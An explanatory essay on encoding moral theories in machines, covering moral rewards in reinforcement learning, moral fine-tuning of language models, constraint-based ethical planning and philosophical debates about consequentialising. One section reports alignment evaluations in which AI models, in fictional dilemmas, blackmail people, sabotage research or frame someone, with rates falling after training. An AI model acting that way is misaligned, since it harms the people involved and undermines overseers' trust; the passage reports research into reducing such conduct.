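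new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q(s, a)).

The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ determines how much the future counts.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote five moral rewards for agents that play repeated games in pairs:

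- **Utilitarian:** the sum of the two players' payoffs.
- **Duty:** −5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
- **Equality:** 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum.
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating, and otherwise 0.
- **Mixed:** half equality and half kindness, with kindness scaled down to a maximum of 1.

They present the last three as versions of virtue ethics. The table gives every reward for their prisoner's dilemma, with the agent's move and payoff first.

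| Moves | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed | Duty, if the opponent last cooperated | Duty, if the opponent last defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the opponent defects | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |

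The equality reward is 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, although both are worse off when they defect. The kindness reward depends only on whether the agent makes the move called "cooperate", not on whether that move helps anyone. Aristotle thought a generous person gives to the right people, in the right amount and at the right time, but the formula includes none of these conditions.

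The duty reward is 0 for either move once the opponent has defected. Tennant and colleagues cite Kant for this reward, but they define duty as conforming to a society's external norms. Kant held that the moral law comes from a person's own reason, so he would have rejected their definition even where he agreed about which move was right.

### What the agents learned

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. An agent's state was the pair of moves from the previous round, so its table had only eight entries. It chose moves at random at first and relied entirely on its table by the end. The discount factor was 0.9.

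In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent, whose reward was its own payoff, learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, duty, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated. They did well with one another, but the selfish agent exploited them in every run. Two equality agents defected against each other in half the runs, and an equality agent exploited the four cooperative agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs.

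Tennant and colleagues attribute the equality agent's behaviour to too little training, and report that it slowly became cooperative in longer runs. The reward explains this when the other player is a cooperator, since cooperating then earns 1 and defecting 0.4. But it can't explain why two equality agents would stop defecting, because each already earns the maximum when both defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, two equality agents still ended up both defecting, the worst outcome, in 40 per cent of runs.

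Tennant and colleagues conclude that rewards based on norms steer agents towards policies that are cooperative but easy to exploit. However, the duty agent's reward can't have taught it to cooperate with a constant defector. Every entry in the agent's Q-table starts at 0. Cooperating always earns 0, and so does defecting after a defection. The agent can avoid every later penalty by cooperating, so the best Q-value in the next state is also 0. The update formula therefore gives 0 for both moves after a defection, and they stay tied however long the training lasts.

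The agent's choice must therefore come from how the program breaks ties, probably by taking the first action on its list. If "defect" had been first, the same reward would have produced Tit for Tat, which a constant defector can exploit only once. The order of the list determined whether a defector could exploit the agent repeatedly, much as the order of the lines in a file determined which of two promises a program would keep.

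Four different formulas led to the same conduct in these games, so nobody could tell from the moves which theory an agent had learned. Later work mixed more than two kinds of agent, and *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that certain moral agents can steer selfish ones towards cooperation.

### The same rewards for a language model

Companies usually adjust a language model's values using people's ratings of its answers, which leaves the values implicit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead used written reward formulas, so anyone can read what the model is trained to do. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection; if only one defected, the defector received 4 and the other player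 0. The prompt gave the payoffs and previous moves, called the options "action1" and "action2", and told the model not to explain its reasoning. The opponent was either Tit for Tat or a second model that was also learning. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over five runs.

The model with the duty reward learned almost never to defect against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate with Tit for Tat. The selfish model learned to defect, which the paper describes as a classic equilibrium against Tit for Tat. But over five rounds, a constant defector gets at most 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 from Tit for Tat, while a cooperator can get 15. The training probably credited each move only with its immediate payoff, so the selfish model learned to ignore the effect of its moves on later rounds.

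Models trained on the selfish reward for the first 500 episodes and on a moral one for the rest ended up playing much like those trained only on the moral one. Tennant and colleagues see this as a way to remove bad habits. Training in the reverse order would presumably remove good habits, since the formula lacks the theory's authority and the model has no reason to be moral apart from its current reward.

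The researchers then gave the models new names for the two moves, a random opponent and four other games. The duty model kept to its norm in all of them. It mostly defected after a defection and almost never after cooperation, so it had learned more than a habit of giving one answer. The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. That was a mistake in a game called Defective Coordination:

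| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Model defects | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Against a random opponent, defecting yields an average combined payoff of 4 and cooperating only 1, so a utilitarian would defect. In training, cooperating had always produced the larger total, so the model could earn its reward without learning to add up the payoffs. The duty norm does no better. It forbids defecting, which could lead to the best outcome for both players, because the researchers call the other move "cooperate".

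Other checks suggest that the models had partly learned labels and positions. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When the prompt described a choice between cleaning a house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it, the models' answers were closer to random, though they still tended to match what each model had been trained to do.

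*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives the model even less of the theory. It computes the best choices for a selfish player and for *homo moralis*, Alger and Weibull's partly Kantian player, and trains GPT-4o to reproduce them. The researchers use the weight on universalising to calculate the choices for *homo moralis*, but they give the model only the resulting choices.

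### A moral theory as a limit on plans

A developer can also keep morality out of the reward. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), give two reasons for doing so. Small changes to a reward can change behaviour in large and unexpected ways, and a single number forces the developer to convert between things that have no common unit, such as minutes of delay and broken duties. In their design the reward describes only the task. A separate moral principle sorts whole policies into moral and immoral ones, and the planner looks for the best moral policy:

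maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π).

Here V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and ρ(π) is true if the policy is moral.

One reward in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* is the model's own payoff, minus 3 if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. If that opponent cooperates again, defecting is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and cooperating is worth 3. If the payoff for defecting rose from 4 to 7, defecting would be worth 4, more than cooperating. Ann's promise had the same weakness when a good enough concert could outweigh it. A constraint against defecting on cooperators would hold however large the payoff for defecting was. Svegliato and colleagues call what an agent gives up by obeying such a constraint the price of morality. They measure it as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and that of the best moral policy.

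Svegliato and colleagues' simplest example is divine command theory, which holds that an act is wrong if a divine being forbids it. The developer lists forbidden states, and a policy is moral only if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one. If hitting a pedestrian is on the list, a self-driving car is not allowed to drive at all, because every journey carries some tiny risk of that. If no policy satisfies the principle, they call the system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider its purpose.

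Another of their examples is the theory of prima facie duties, in which a weightier duty can override a lighter one when they conflict. In the planner, each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay below a tolerance. The car can now drive, but the developer has to choose the penalties and the tolerance, and the planner will use up the whole tolerance whenever neglecting duties gets the task done faster. In the original theory, only another duty can excuse neglecting a duty, and saving time on a delivery would seldom count as one.

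Planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and took less time with this method than when they altered the decision model directly. That is a good reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that the constraints match the theories. Svegliato and colleagues say their versions may not capture every nuance. They also suggest that ρ could require a policy to universalise without contradiction, as Kant demanded, but a developer would then have to write the test that Singh and Olson had so much trouble with. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein add constraints for theories that depend on a moral community in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*.

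### Which theories fit a single reward?

Utilitarianism fits best, because it adds up people's welfare and the learning method adds up rewards. But the agent must be able to observe everyone's payoffs, and someone must have put them on a common scale. Utilitarians also generally deny that a benefit matters less just because it comes later, whereas with a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit ten rounds from now counts for about 35 per cent of the same benefit today.

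A reward penalty represents an absolute prohibition badly. Suppose an agent loses 5 points each time it lies, and one lie today would prevent it from telling two tomorrow. An agent that maximises reward tells the lie, since losing 5 now is better than losing 10 later, even after discounting. Someone who thinks lying is absolutely forbidden would not lie to reduce the total number of lies. To represent that view, the developer needs a constraint that rules out today's lie whatever it would prevent.

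Equality is hard to capture in a reward that is given one round at a time. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 2, and if both defect they get 1 each. Two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 each and end up equal. But the equality reward is only 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, in each of those rounds, and it is 1 when both defect. An equality agent therefore earns more reward when both players defect in every round than when they take turns. Basing the reward on each player's running total, and adding those totals to the state, would fix this.

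Kant's duty to help others does not fit well as either a reward or a constraint. A reward would make more help always better, and a constraint would need a minimum amount of help, which Kant never gave. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* uses both formats. For an obligation to achieve something, a trained network selects one action in each state, while an obligation to avoid something permits any course of action that makes a violation unlikely enough. Neither treatment fits a duty that requires a person to help sometimes but lets them choose when and whom.

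Developers who want to use several theories at once can rank them instead of adding them together. This avoids converting one theory's units into another's, but someone still has to choose the ranks. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) tests a planner on a case in which Hal could steal insulin from Carla to save his life. When the theories that represent their two interests have equal rank, the planner has Hal steal, because his life is at greater risk. Adding a law against stealing doesn't change the decision, but it raises the plan's score for non-acceptability, which indicates that a dilemma remains.

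### Training on written reasons

All these methods evaluate a machine's actions. A language model can also write out reasons for its actions, and *MoralReason* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to that reasoning. A model trained to reason deontologically scored 0.657 for agreement with that framework on dilemmas unlike those in training, up from about 0.21. The method also worked for utilitarianism, but virtue ethics remained difficult.

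Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, has moved further from formulas. Its *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduces a long prose document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and explains why. The constitution defends this approach on the grounds that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, while good judgment can adapt to new ones, in a passage quoted in Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the page that hosts the document, calls it the "final authority on our vision for Claude". This authority is over the company's other guidance and training, and it differs from the authority Kant claimed for the moral law.

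The constitution still has to be turned into training data before it can affect a model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table gives average rates of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.

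| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The AI behaves well throughout the first two sets of dilemmas, so its verdicts can't explain the difference between 15 and 3 per cent. To get the fuller reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted them before training. The advice conversations, in which the user faced the hard choice, were more efficient still, with about a tenth as much text as the first set of dilemmas. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its conduct,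 whereas training on close copies of the test mostly improved scores on the test.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written about blackmail.

This is good evidence that examples with reasons can change conduct more widely than examples of good conduct alone. It is weaker evidence that the reasons caused the difference, because the extra instructions and the rewriting changed the tone and content of the answers as well as their arguments. Scores also improved faster when the researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools to other training conversations, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand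 why their methods work, and their impression is that principles and demonstrations work best together.

The improvement may also have limits that these tests missed. Lindsey (2026), writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, states in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing how their most successful methods performed on older models and a limited set of tests.

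Neither account settles whether a model holds a moral theory. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who refuses to blackmail people because it is wrong should refuse under any name. But people also behave differently in different roles, and we don't usually conclude that they have no moral views.

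Reading the model's explanations doesn't resolve the question either, because training shapes the explanations too. In the experiments with dilemmas and advice, the model's reasons came from explanations addressed to the user, and the researchers had switched off its longer private reasoning. Lindsey reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is partly why the team now looks for a model's reasons in its internal activations.

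## If two theories give the same verdicts, are they the same theory?

Agents trained on four different moral rewards made the same moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Philosophers debate the more general question of whether every moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism that gives exactly the same verdicts, and whether the result would still be the original theory.

James Dreier described a method for doing this in 1993 and called it consequentialising. In *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, Portmore (2007) describes the method as taking whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and making it relevant to how outcomes are ranked instead. If a theory forbids lying, the rewritten version ranks outcomes lower when they contain a lie. An outcome must then include the act itself as well as its effects. If Ann lies, Dreier calls the fact that she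 has lied a "constitutive consequence" of her lying.

### Counting lies

Suppose a theory forbids lying even to prevent two lies by other people. It would forbid Ann from telling a lie that would stop Ben and Carla from telling one each. But if all lies are equally bad, one lie is better than two, so the rewritten theory requires Ann to lie.

Counting Ann's lies as three times as bad as anybody else's would correct the verdict for Ann. It would also require Ben to lie whenever he could stop Ann from lying once, which the original theory forbids too. Each person therefore needs a separate ranking, in which only that person's lies count. (An outcome that ranks higher relative to Ann need not be better *for* her, since she may gain nothing by being honest.)

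The ranking must also change over time. Otherwise Ann would lie today to avoid telling two lies tomorrow, like the learning agent that lost points for every lie. The table shows how many lies count against each choice under three ways of counting.

| Lies that count | To stop Ben and Carla: Ann lies | Ann doesn't lie | To stop her own later lies: Ann lies | Ann doesn't lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
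| Everybody's | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann's | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann's, today | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row forbids the lie in both cases, as the original theory does.

In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet points out that the repair gives up impartiality, which many people find attractive in consequentialism. Ann and Ben can now agree on all the facts and still rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders without either being mistaken, and Ann's own ranking changes from one day to the next. The philosopher Mark Schroeder objects that only theorists use the term "better relative to Ann", so it is hard to see why anyone would find it obvious that people may always bring about what is better in this sense.

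Ann also can't learn anything new about right and wrong from the ranking, because we must already know whether she breaks the rule against lying in an outcome before we can rank it. A utilitarian, by contrast, can work out from facts about people's happiness that an act nobody had considered is wrong.

### What the rewriting is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* distinguishes the different aims that consequentialisers have. Portmore wants a better moral theory. Many people reject utilitarianism's verdicts but find it hard to believe that bringing about the best outcome could be wrong. Portmore keeps a version of that thought, in which whether an act is right depends on which outcome the agent ought to prefer. Ann ought to prefer the outcome in which she is honest, because she has a responsibility for her own conduct that she doesn't have for Ben's. This gives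 the ranking of outcomes some support independent of the original theory's verdicts. If a preference that seems right conflicts with one of those verdicts, we may have to give up the verdict.

Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. He holds that two theories that agree on every possible act are the same theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He and Portmore can't both be right, since a change of notation wouldn't make a theory any more attractive. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, argues that none of the consequentialisers' arguments is a serious threat to a committed opponent. (This is S. Andrew Schroeder, not Mark.)

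Seth Lazar rewrites his duty-based theory as a ranking for a practical reason. He wants to use decision theory to work out what to do under uncertainty, but decision theory requires outcomes with values attached, which a list of duties doesn't provide.

A theory's verdicts about outcomes that are sure to happen don't determine what scores those outcomes should get. Suppose a theory ranks outcome A above B and B above C. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit that order, and so do scores of 3, 1 and 0. A coin toss between A and C is worth 1.5 on both scales, so getting B for sure is better than the toss on the first scale but worse on the second. Harsanyi could take his numbers from people's choices between gambles, but a rule against lying doesn't include such choices, so somebody has to decide how much worse one wrong is than another.

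### Which theories resist

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, asks which theories nobody can rewrite. He makes the task as easy as he can by ignoring reasons altogether. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that the permitted options are always the highest-ranked ones available. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

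- **Agent neutrality.** It permits the same options to anyone who faces the same choice.
- **No moral dilemmas.** It always permits at least one option.
- **Dominance.** If it permits A and forbids B when both are available, it never permits B when A is available.

Brown ranks one world at least as high as another if the theory permits choosing the first when only those two are available. He then has to show that these comparisons are transitive. Suppose they aren't, because the theory permits B in a choice between A and B, and C in a choice between B and C, but forbids C in a choice between A and C. Now suppose all three are available.

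1. In the choice between A and C, the theory forbids C and must permit something, so it permits A. By dominance, it forbids C whenever A is available, including now.
2. If it now permitted B while forbidding C, dominance would make it forbid C in a choice with B. But it permits C there, so it must now forbid B.
3. If it now permitted A while forbidding B, it would by the same reasoning have to forbid B in a choice with A. But it permits B there, so it must now forbid A.
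4. The theory forbids all three options, which is a moral dilemma.

The rule against lying violates agent neutrality. If Ann must choose between a world in which only she lies and one in which only Ben lies, the rule requires her to choose the world in which Ben lies. Given the same choice, Ben must choose the world in which Ann lies. A theory that forbids breaking any promise produces a dilemma when Ann has promised to be in two places at nine o'clock.

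Dominance is less intuitive. Brown's example is a satisficing version of utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative.

| Well-being of the options | Lowest permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

The theory permits 100 and forbids 80 in the first choice, but permits both in the second. No single ranking can place 80 both below 100 and equal to it.

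Dreier claims only that we can rewrite every *plausible* theory, and he thinks a theory is implausible if it sometimes forbids everything a person can do. Martin Peterson would instead let the ranking run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option ranks below another and all three are wrong. Brown doesn't allow circular rankings, and it is hard to see what someone using one would be maximising.

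Agent neutrality matters most, because so much of ordinary morality violates it. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person. Ann's choices then depend only on how the pairs containing Ann compare with one another. No one's choices depend on how Ann's pairs compare with Ben's, so many rankings fit the same verdicts and none of them is *the* good. A consequentialiser can reply that these extra comparisons are unnecessary and that one ranking per person is enough. Brown would say that people then have many different things to maximise instead of one. The disagreement is then mostly about how to use the word "consequentialism". Both sides assume that a consequentialist can accept rules like Ann's only by making value relative to the agent. Howard argues against this assumption in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*.

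Brown thinks consequentialists should welcome these limits, because a view compatible with every possible set of verdicts would have no content.

### Does the rewriting lose the explanation?

Brown argues that a consequentialist copy of a theory doesn't turn the original into consequentialism, even if their verdicts match perfectly. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and he instead builds an exact copy of it in blue, your own house is still red. Brown suggests that consequentialisers define "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. The original theory then implies that people should maximise the good, but only in this technical sense of the word.

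Dreier would say that the two theories are the same theory. In his view, our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separated from our idea of what to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the two ideas do seem to differ. A parent may be morally required to hand a daughter over to the police, yet may be right to prefer the outcome in which she stays free.

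Another example in the encyclopedia counts against Dreier, though it appears there for a different purpose. Some believers hold that an act is right because God wills it, and that God, being good, wills whatever produces the most happiness. Utilitarians hold that the act is right because it produces the most happiness. They agree about every act. But if the believers became convinced that God wills torture, they would have to accept that torture is right, and the utilitarians would not. No similar discovery is possible about Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dreier can answer that if God could will torture, the theories don't agree on every possible act, and if God couldn't, the believers are imagining something impossible. Still, people often ask what would follow if one of their convictions were false, and here the two theories give different answers.

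Paul Hurley points out that the method also works in reverse. Someone can turn a consequentialist's ranking of outcomes into a matching ranking of acts, then claim that the acts are right because of their own value rather than their consequences. Portmore himself showed how to "Kantianise" utilitarianism, by insisting that we treat humanity as an end exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximising total utility. Baumann concludes in *Going Algorithmic* that if matching verdicts made everybody a consequentialist, they would also make everybody a Kantian. Portmore agrees with the critics, against Dreier, that theories with the same verdicts can differ over what makes acts right.

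Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that rewriting a theory in consequentialist terms destroys the reason for doing so. He argues that people find consequentialism compelling because they think acting is just producing outcomes, in which case only a bad outcome could make an act wrong. His test case is a villain who can make people disappear by willing it, without moving.

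- Five people are about to disappear. The villain saves them by making a sixth person, who was in no danger, disappear.
- Six people are about to disappear. The villain can save either five of them or the sixth, and he saves the five.

Both acts have the same effects: one person disappears and five survive. Most opponents of consequentialism think that the first is a killing and much worse. A consequentialiser who agrees has to say that the killing is bad in itself. But Muñoz argues that if acting is only producing outcomes, nothing makes the two acts different. Adding that the first act also "produces" a killing doesn't help, because that is true only if the acts already differ. The natural explanation is that the sixth person was safe and had a right to be left alone. That is a reason to respond to someone's situation rather than to bring about an outcome. Anyone who accepts such reasons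 no longer has grounds for thinking that the best outcome always justifies an act.

Consequentialisers can reply that the victim's claim to respect does explain the wrong, but indirectly. It explains why the villain ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't kill, which in turn explains why killing is wrong. Portmore develops such a view, which he calls "Kantsequentialist", in *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021). The view combines agent-relative consequentialism with Kantian ideas.

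This answers the complaint that a consequentialised theory is about keeping one's own hands clean, but it is a weaker answer to Muñoz. If the victim's claim can explain what the villain ought to prefer, we need a reason to think it can't directly explain what he ought to do. Portmore's reason is that every intentional act aims at making the world go a certain way, so reasons for acting must come from reasons for wanting the world to go that way. But Muñoz thinks a consequentialiser has already given up that view of action.

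### What matters and how it matters

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) propose a way of writing down a theory that includes its reasons. They begin by objecting that a ranking of outcomes doesn't fully explain why one act is permitted and another is not, because we can still ask why one outcome ranks higher.

Their model represents a theory in two parts. The first lists, for each situation K, the properties that matter there. The second is a weighing relation, which determines which sets of properties outweigh or tie with which others. Write N(x, K) for the relevant properties that option x has in situation K. Then x is permitted in K if

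N(x, K) outweighs or ties with N(y, K), for every available option y.

A property can depend on the situation as well as on the option, so the model can handle an example of Sen's that no ranking of options can. In the example, a polite guest doesn't take the biggest slice of cake. If the slices are big, medium and small, the guest may take the medium one, but if the big one has gone, the guest may take only the small one. The only property that matters is being smaller than some other slice on offer, and a slice that has this property outweighs one that doesn't.

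Ann's rule against lying no longer needs a ranking that changes with the person and the day. The relevant property is "the person choosing now tells a lie", and any option without it ranks above any option with it. Dietrich and List treat a case from Bernard Williams in much the same way. Jim can kill one prisoner, or refuse and let an army captain kill ten. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should kill the prisoner. If it also matters whether the person choosing does the killing, and this outweighs any number of deaths, he should refuse.

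The model can also distinguish theories that give the same verdict on every choice. Ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests, has at least two versions.

| | Egoism by name | Egoism by role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What matters when Ann chooses | Ann's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
| What matters when Ben chooses | Ben's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
| How it matters | More outweighs less | More outweighs less |
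| Does the same thing matter in every choice? | No | Yes |
| Does it depend only on the outcome? | Yes | No, also on who is choosing |

Suppose one option gives Ann 5 and Ben 1, and another gives Ann 3 and Ben 9. Under both versions, Ann should take the first option and Ben the second, and the versions agree in every other case too. Yet by Dietrich and List's definitions, the first version is consequentialist and relativist, while the second is neither.

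They also prove that some structural differences never show up in verdicts. For every theory on which different things matter in different situations, there is another theory with the same verdicts on which the same things matter in every situation. Other differences do show up. For example, no theory on which only the slices' own properties matter can reproduce the polite guest's choices.

### Does the model capture reasons or record them?

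Dietrich and List compare the problem to one in the philosophy of science, where two theories can predict the same observations but explain them differently. Such differences don't matter to someone who thinks theories are only tools for prediction, or to someone who thinks a moral theory is only a device for producing verdicts. For everyone else, a model that includes the reasons for the verdicts is better than one that only ranks the options.

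But the model contains only the reasons that somebody puts into it. Dietrich and List show that if any property may count as relevant, we can represent any set of verdicts, using properties such as "being option x in situation K". Such a representation explains nothing, so they limit the properties that a theory may use, perhaps to ones that people find natural or simple. Whoever sets that limit must already have a view about what could count as a moral reason.

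The believers think that God wills exactly the acts that produce the most happiness. The model can list "God wills it" and "it produces the most happiness" as two properties, but swapping their names would leave every calculation the same. In the model, the believers' theory differs from the utilitarians' only in these labels, which mean something only to people who already know what God and happiness are.

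The complaint about rankings also applies to the weighing relation, which specifies that killing by one's own hand outweighs ten deaths but includes no explanation of why. Kant and Williams would each have said more about that. So the model records what a theory treats as a reason, but not why it is one. This record is still useful because it shows where to look for a case on which two theories disagree.

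### Choosing cases to test a program

Suppose a developer checks a program's verdicts on a thousand cases to find out which moral theory it follows. A program that simply stores those thousand answers would do equally well. The philosopher Benjamin Sachs has pointed out that a long enough list of dos and don'ts can match any theory's verdicts, and Shelly Kagan compared such a list to a shopping list. A stored list also doesn't determine the answers to new cases. If there are ten more cases in which an act is either permitted or forbidden, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer them, all consistent with the first thousand answers.

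A developer usually has a few candidate theories in mind, and a well-chosen case can eliminate some of them. A program's refusal to let Ann lie for money fits all three ways of counting lies. Asking whether she may lie to stop Ben and Carla from lying separates the first way from the other two, and asking whether she may lie now to prevent her own lies tomorrow separates those two. A satisficing utilitarian and an ordinary one agree whenever the second-best option falls below 80 per cent of the best, so a thousand choices between options worth 100 and 50 would not distinguish them, but one choice between 100 and 90 might.

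So the number of cases matters less than whether they vary the right things. A program tested only on Ann's choices might encode egoism or the view that everyone should serve Ann, and testing it on Ben's choices would show which. Singh's axiom passed all eight of her tests even though it prohibited every well-formed maxim, because none of them checked whether it permitted anything. The choices of the language model trained on a utilitarian reward looked utilitarian until it played a game in which defecting gave the larger total.

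The two versions of egoism always give the same verdict, so no new case will separate them. If a program is written by hand, a reader can check in the code whether it looks up each person's welfare by name or the welfare of whoever is choosing. A trained language model has no such line of code, so its developers have to look for the difference in its internal activations, if it exists.

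## Can a moral theory be followed as a step-by-step procedure at all?

A developer who tests a program on well-chosen cases assumes that a moral theory can work as a procedure. Somebody describes the situation, and the program applies a rule to the description and soon returns a verdict. Critics have attacked each of these steps. Elizabeth Anscombe thought Kant's rule was useless unless somebody specified which descriptions were relevant. John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy doubted that any set of rules captures what a good person knows. Computer scientists have shown that some verdicts would take far too long to compute and that no general method exists for others.

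### Which description counts?

*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) tells a story about KantBot, a robot that keeps ruining surprise parties because it refuses to lie. Suppose Ann is planning a surprise party for Carla and tells her, "I'm working on Saturday." Kant's universal law test applies to maxims, and Ann's statement fits several.

| Description of the act | What if everyone did it? | Verdict |
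| --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about my plans whenever it suits me | Nobody would believe what people say about their plans, so the lie would fail | Forbidden |
| Hiding a surprise party from the guest of honour | Many people already do, and the parties still come as a surprise | Permitted |
| Telling Carla on the first Friday in December that I have to work | Hardly anyone could ever do it, so nothing would change | Permitted |

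The last description passes for a bad reason. "Stealing Carla's purse on the first Friday in December" would pass too.

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, objected that Kant never considered that someone might relevantly describe a lie as anything but a lie. She made the same complaint about Mill, who held that we should follow a principle that rests on utility if the act falls under only one, and work out the consequences if it falls under none or under several that conflict. Ann's remark falls under "do not lie". If we also describe it as preparing a treat for a friend, it falls under "be kind to your friends" too. So the description determines whether Ann should obey a rule or calculate the consequences. Similarly, renaming the options changed what Roemer's Kantians should do, and the theorem provers of Singh and Olson test whatever maxim the user types in.

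A program can't solve the problem by trying every description. If ten features of Ann's situation could each be included in her maxim or left out, she has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, maxims to test. If the program permits an act whenever at least one maxim passes, it will permit almost everything, because a narrow enough maxim always passes. Requiring every maxim to pass would forbid many harmless acts. For example, "shop at nine to avoid the queue" fails because everyone would then be queuing at nine.

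The philosopher Onora O'Neill called this the problem of relevant descriptions. Her book *Acting on Principle* (2013, first published in 1975) argues that it arises for any theory that tests principles and claims to guide action. Her solution is to take the description from the agent's own maxim. Ann would have told the same lie on a Thursday, so the day is not part of her maxim, and the last row of the table no longer applies. But a maxim includes only what the agent has noticed. A bully who sees his cruelty as a joke acts on the maxim of making his friends laugh, which passes the test.

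Barbara Herman's answer, in passages quoted in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (O'Neill, 2004), is that moral agents need training to see situations in terms of their morally significant features. They learn what she calls rules of moral salience, which give them the categories in which to state a maxim before they test it. Someone with this training would see the bully's joke as a humiliation, and the maxim of humiliating people for fun is much less likely to pass.

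If the rules of salience come only from upbringing, a child raised among bullies learns the wrong ones, and Kant's test can't correct the child because the child never applies it to the right description. Herman therefore looks for the rules' foundation in the moral law itself. O'Neill thinks the passages in Kant that Herman relies on are about the status of practical reason, not about judgment.

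Under both answers, the hardest work for a programmer comes before the test. The code for the test could be short, but its input would have to come from trained moral perception, and neither philosopher gives steps for that. O'Neill wouldn't consider this a failure, since she thinks principles limit what we may do and finding an act within those limits takes judgment.

### Is there a rule to write down?

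In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell argued that nobody can reduce a good person's outlook to a set of rules. However carefully we wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and, after 1,000, writes 1,004. The pupil could similarly misread any formula we showed him. People continue the series alike because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing at each step. McDowell thought that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, a kind person who can't state a formula for kindness may still be perfectly rational.

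Anscombe had made a related point about debts. If Ann orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them with a bill, she normally owes him money. She wouldn't if they were rehearsing a play. We can give examples of such exceptions but not a complete list, because someone can always imagine a further circumstance that changes whether she owes him.

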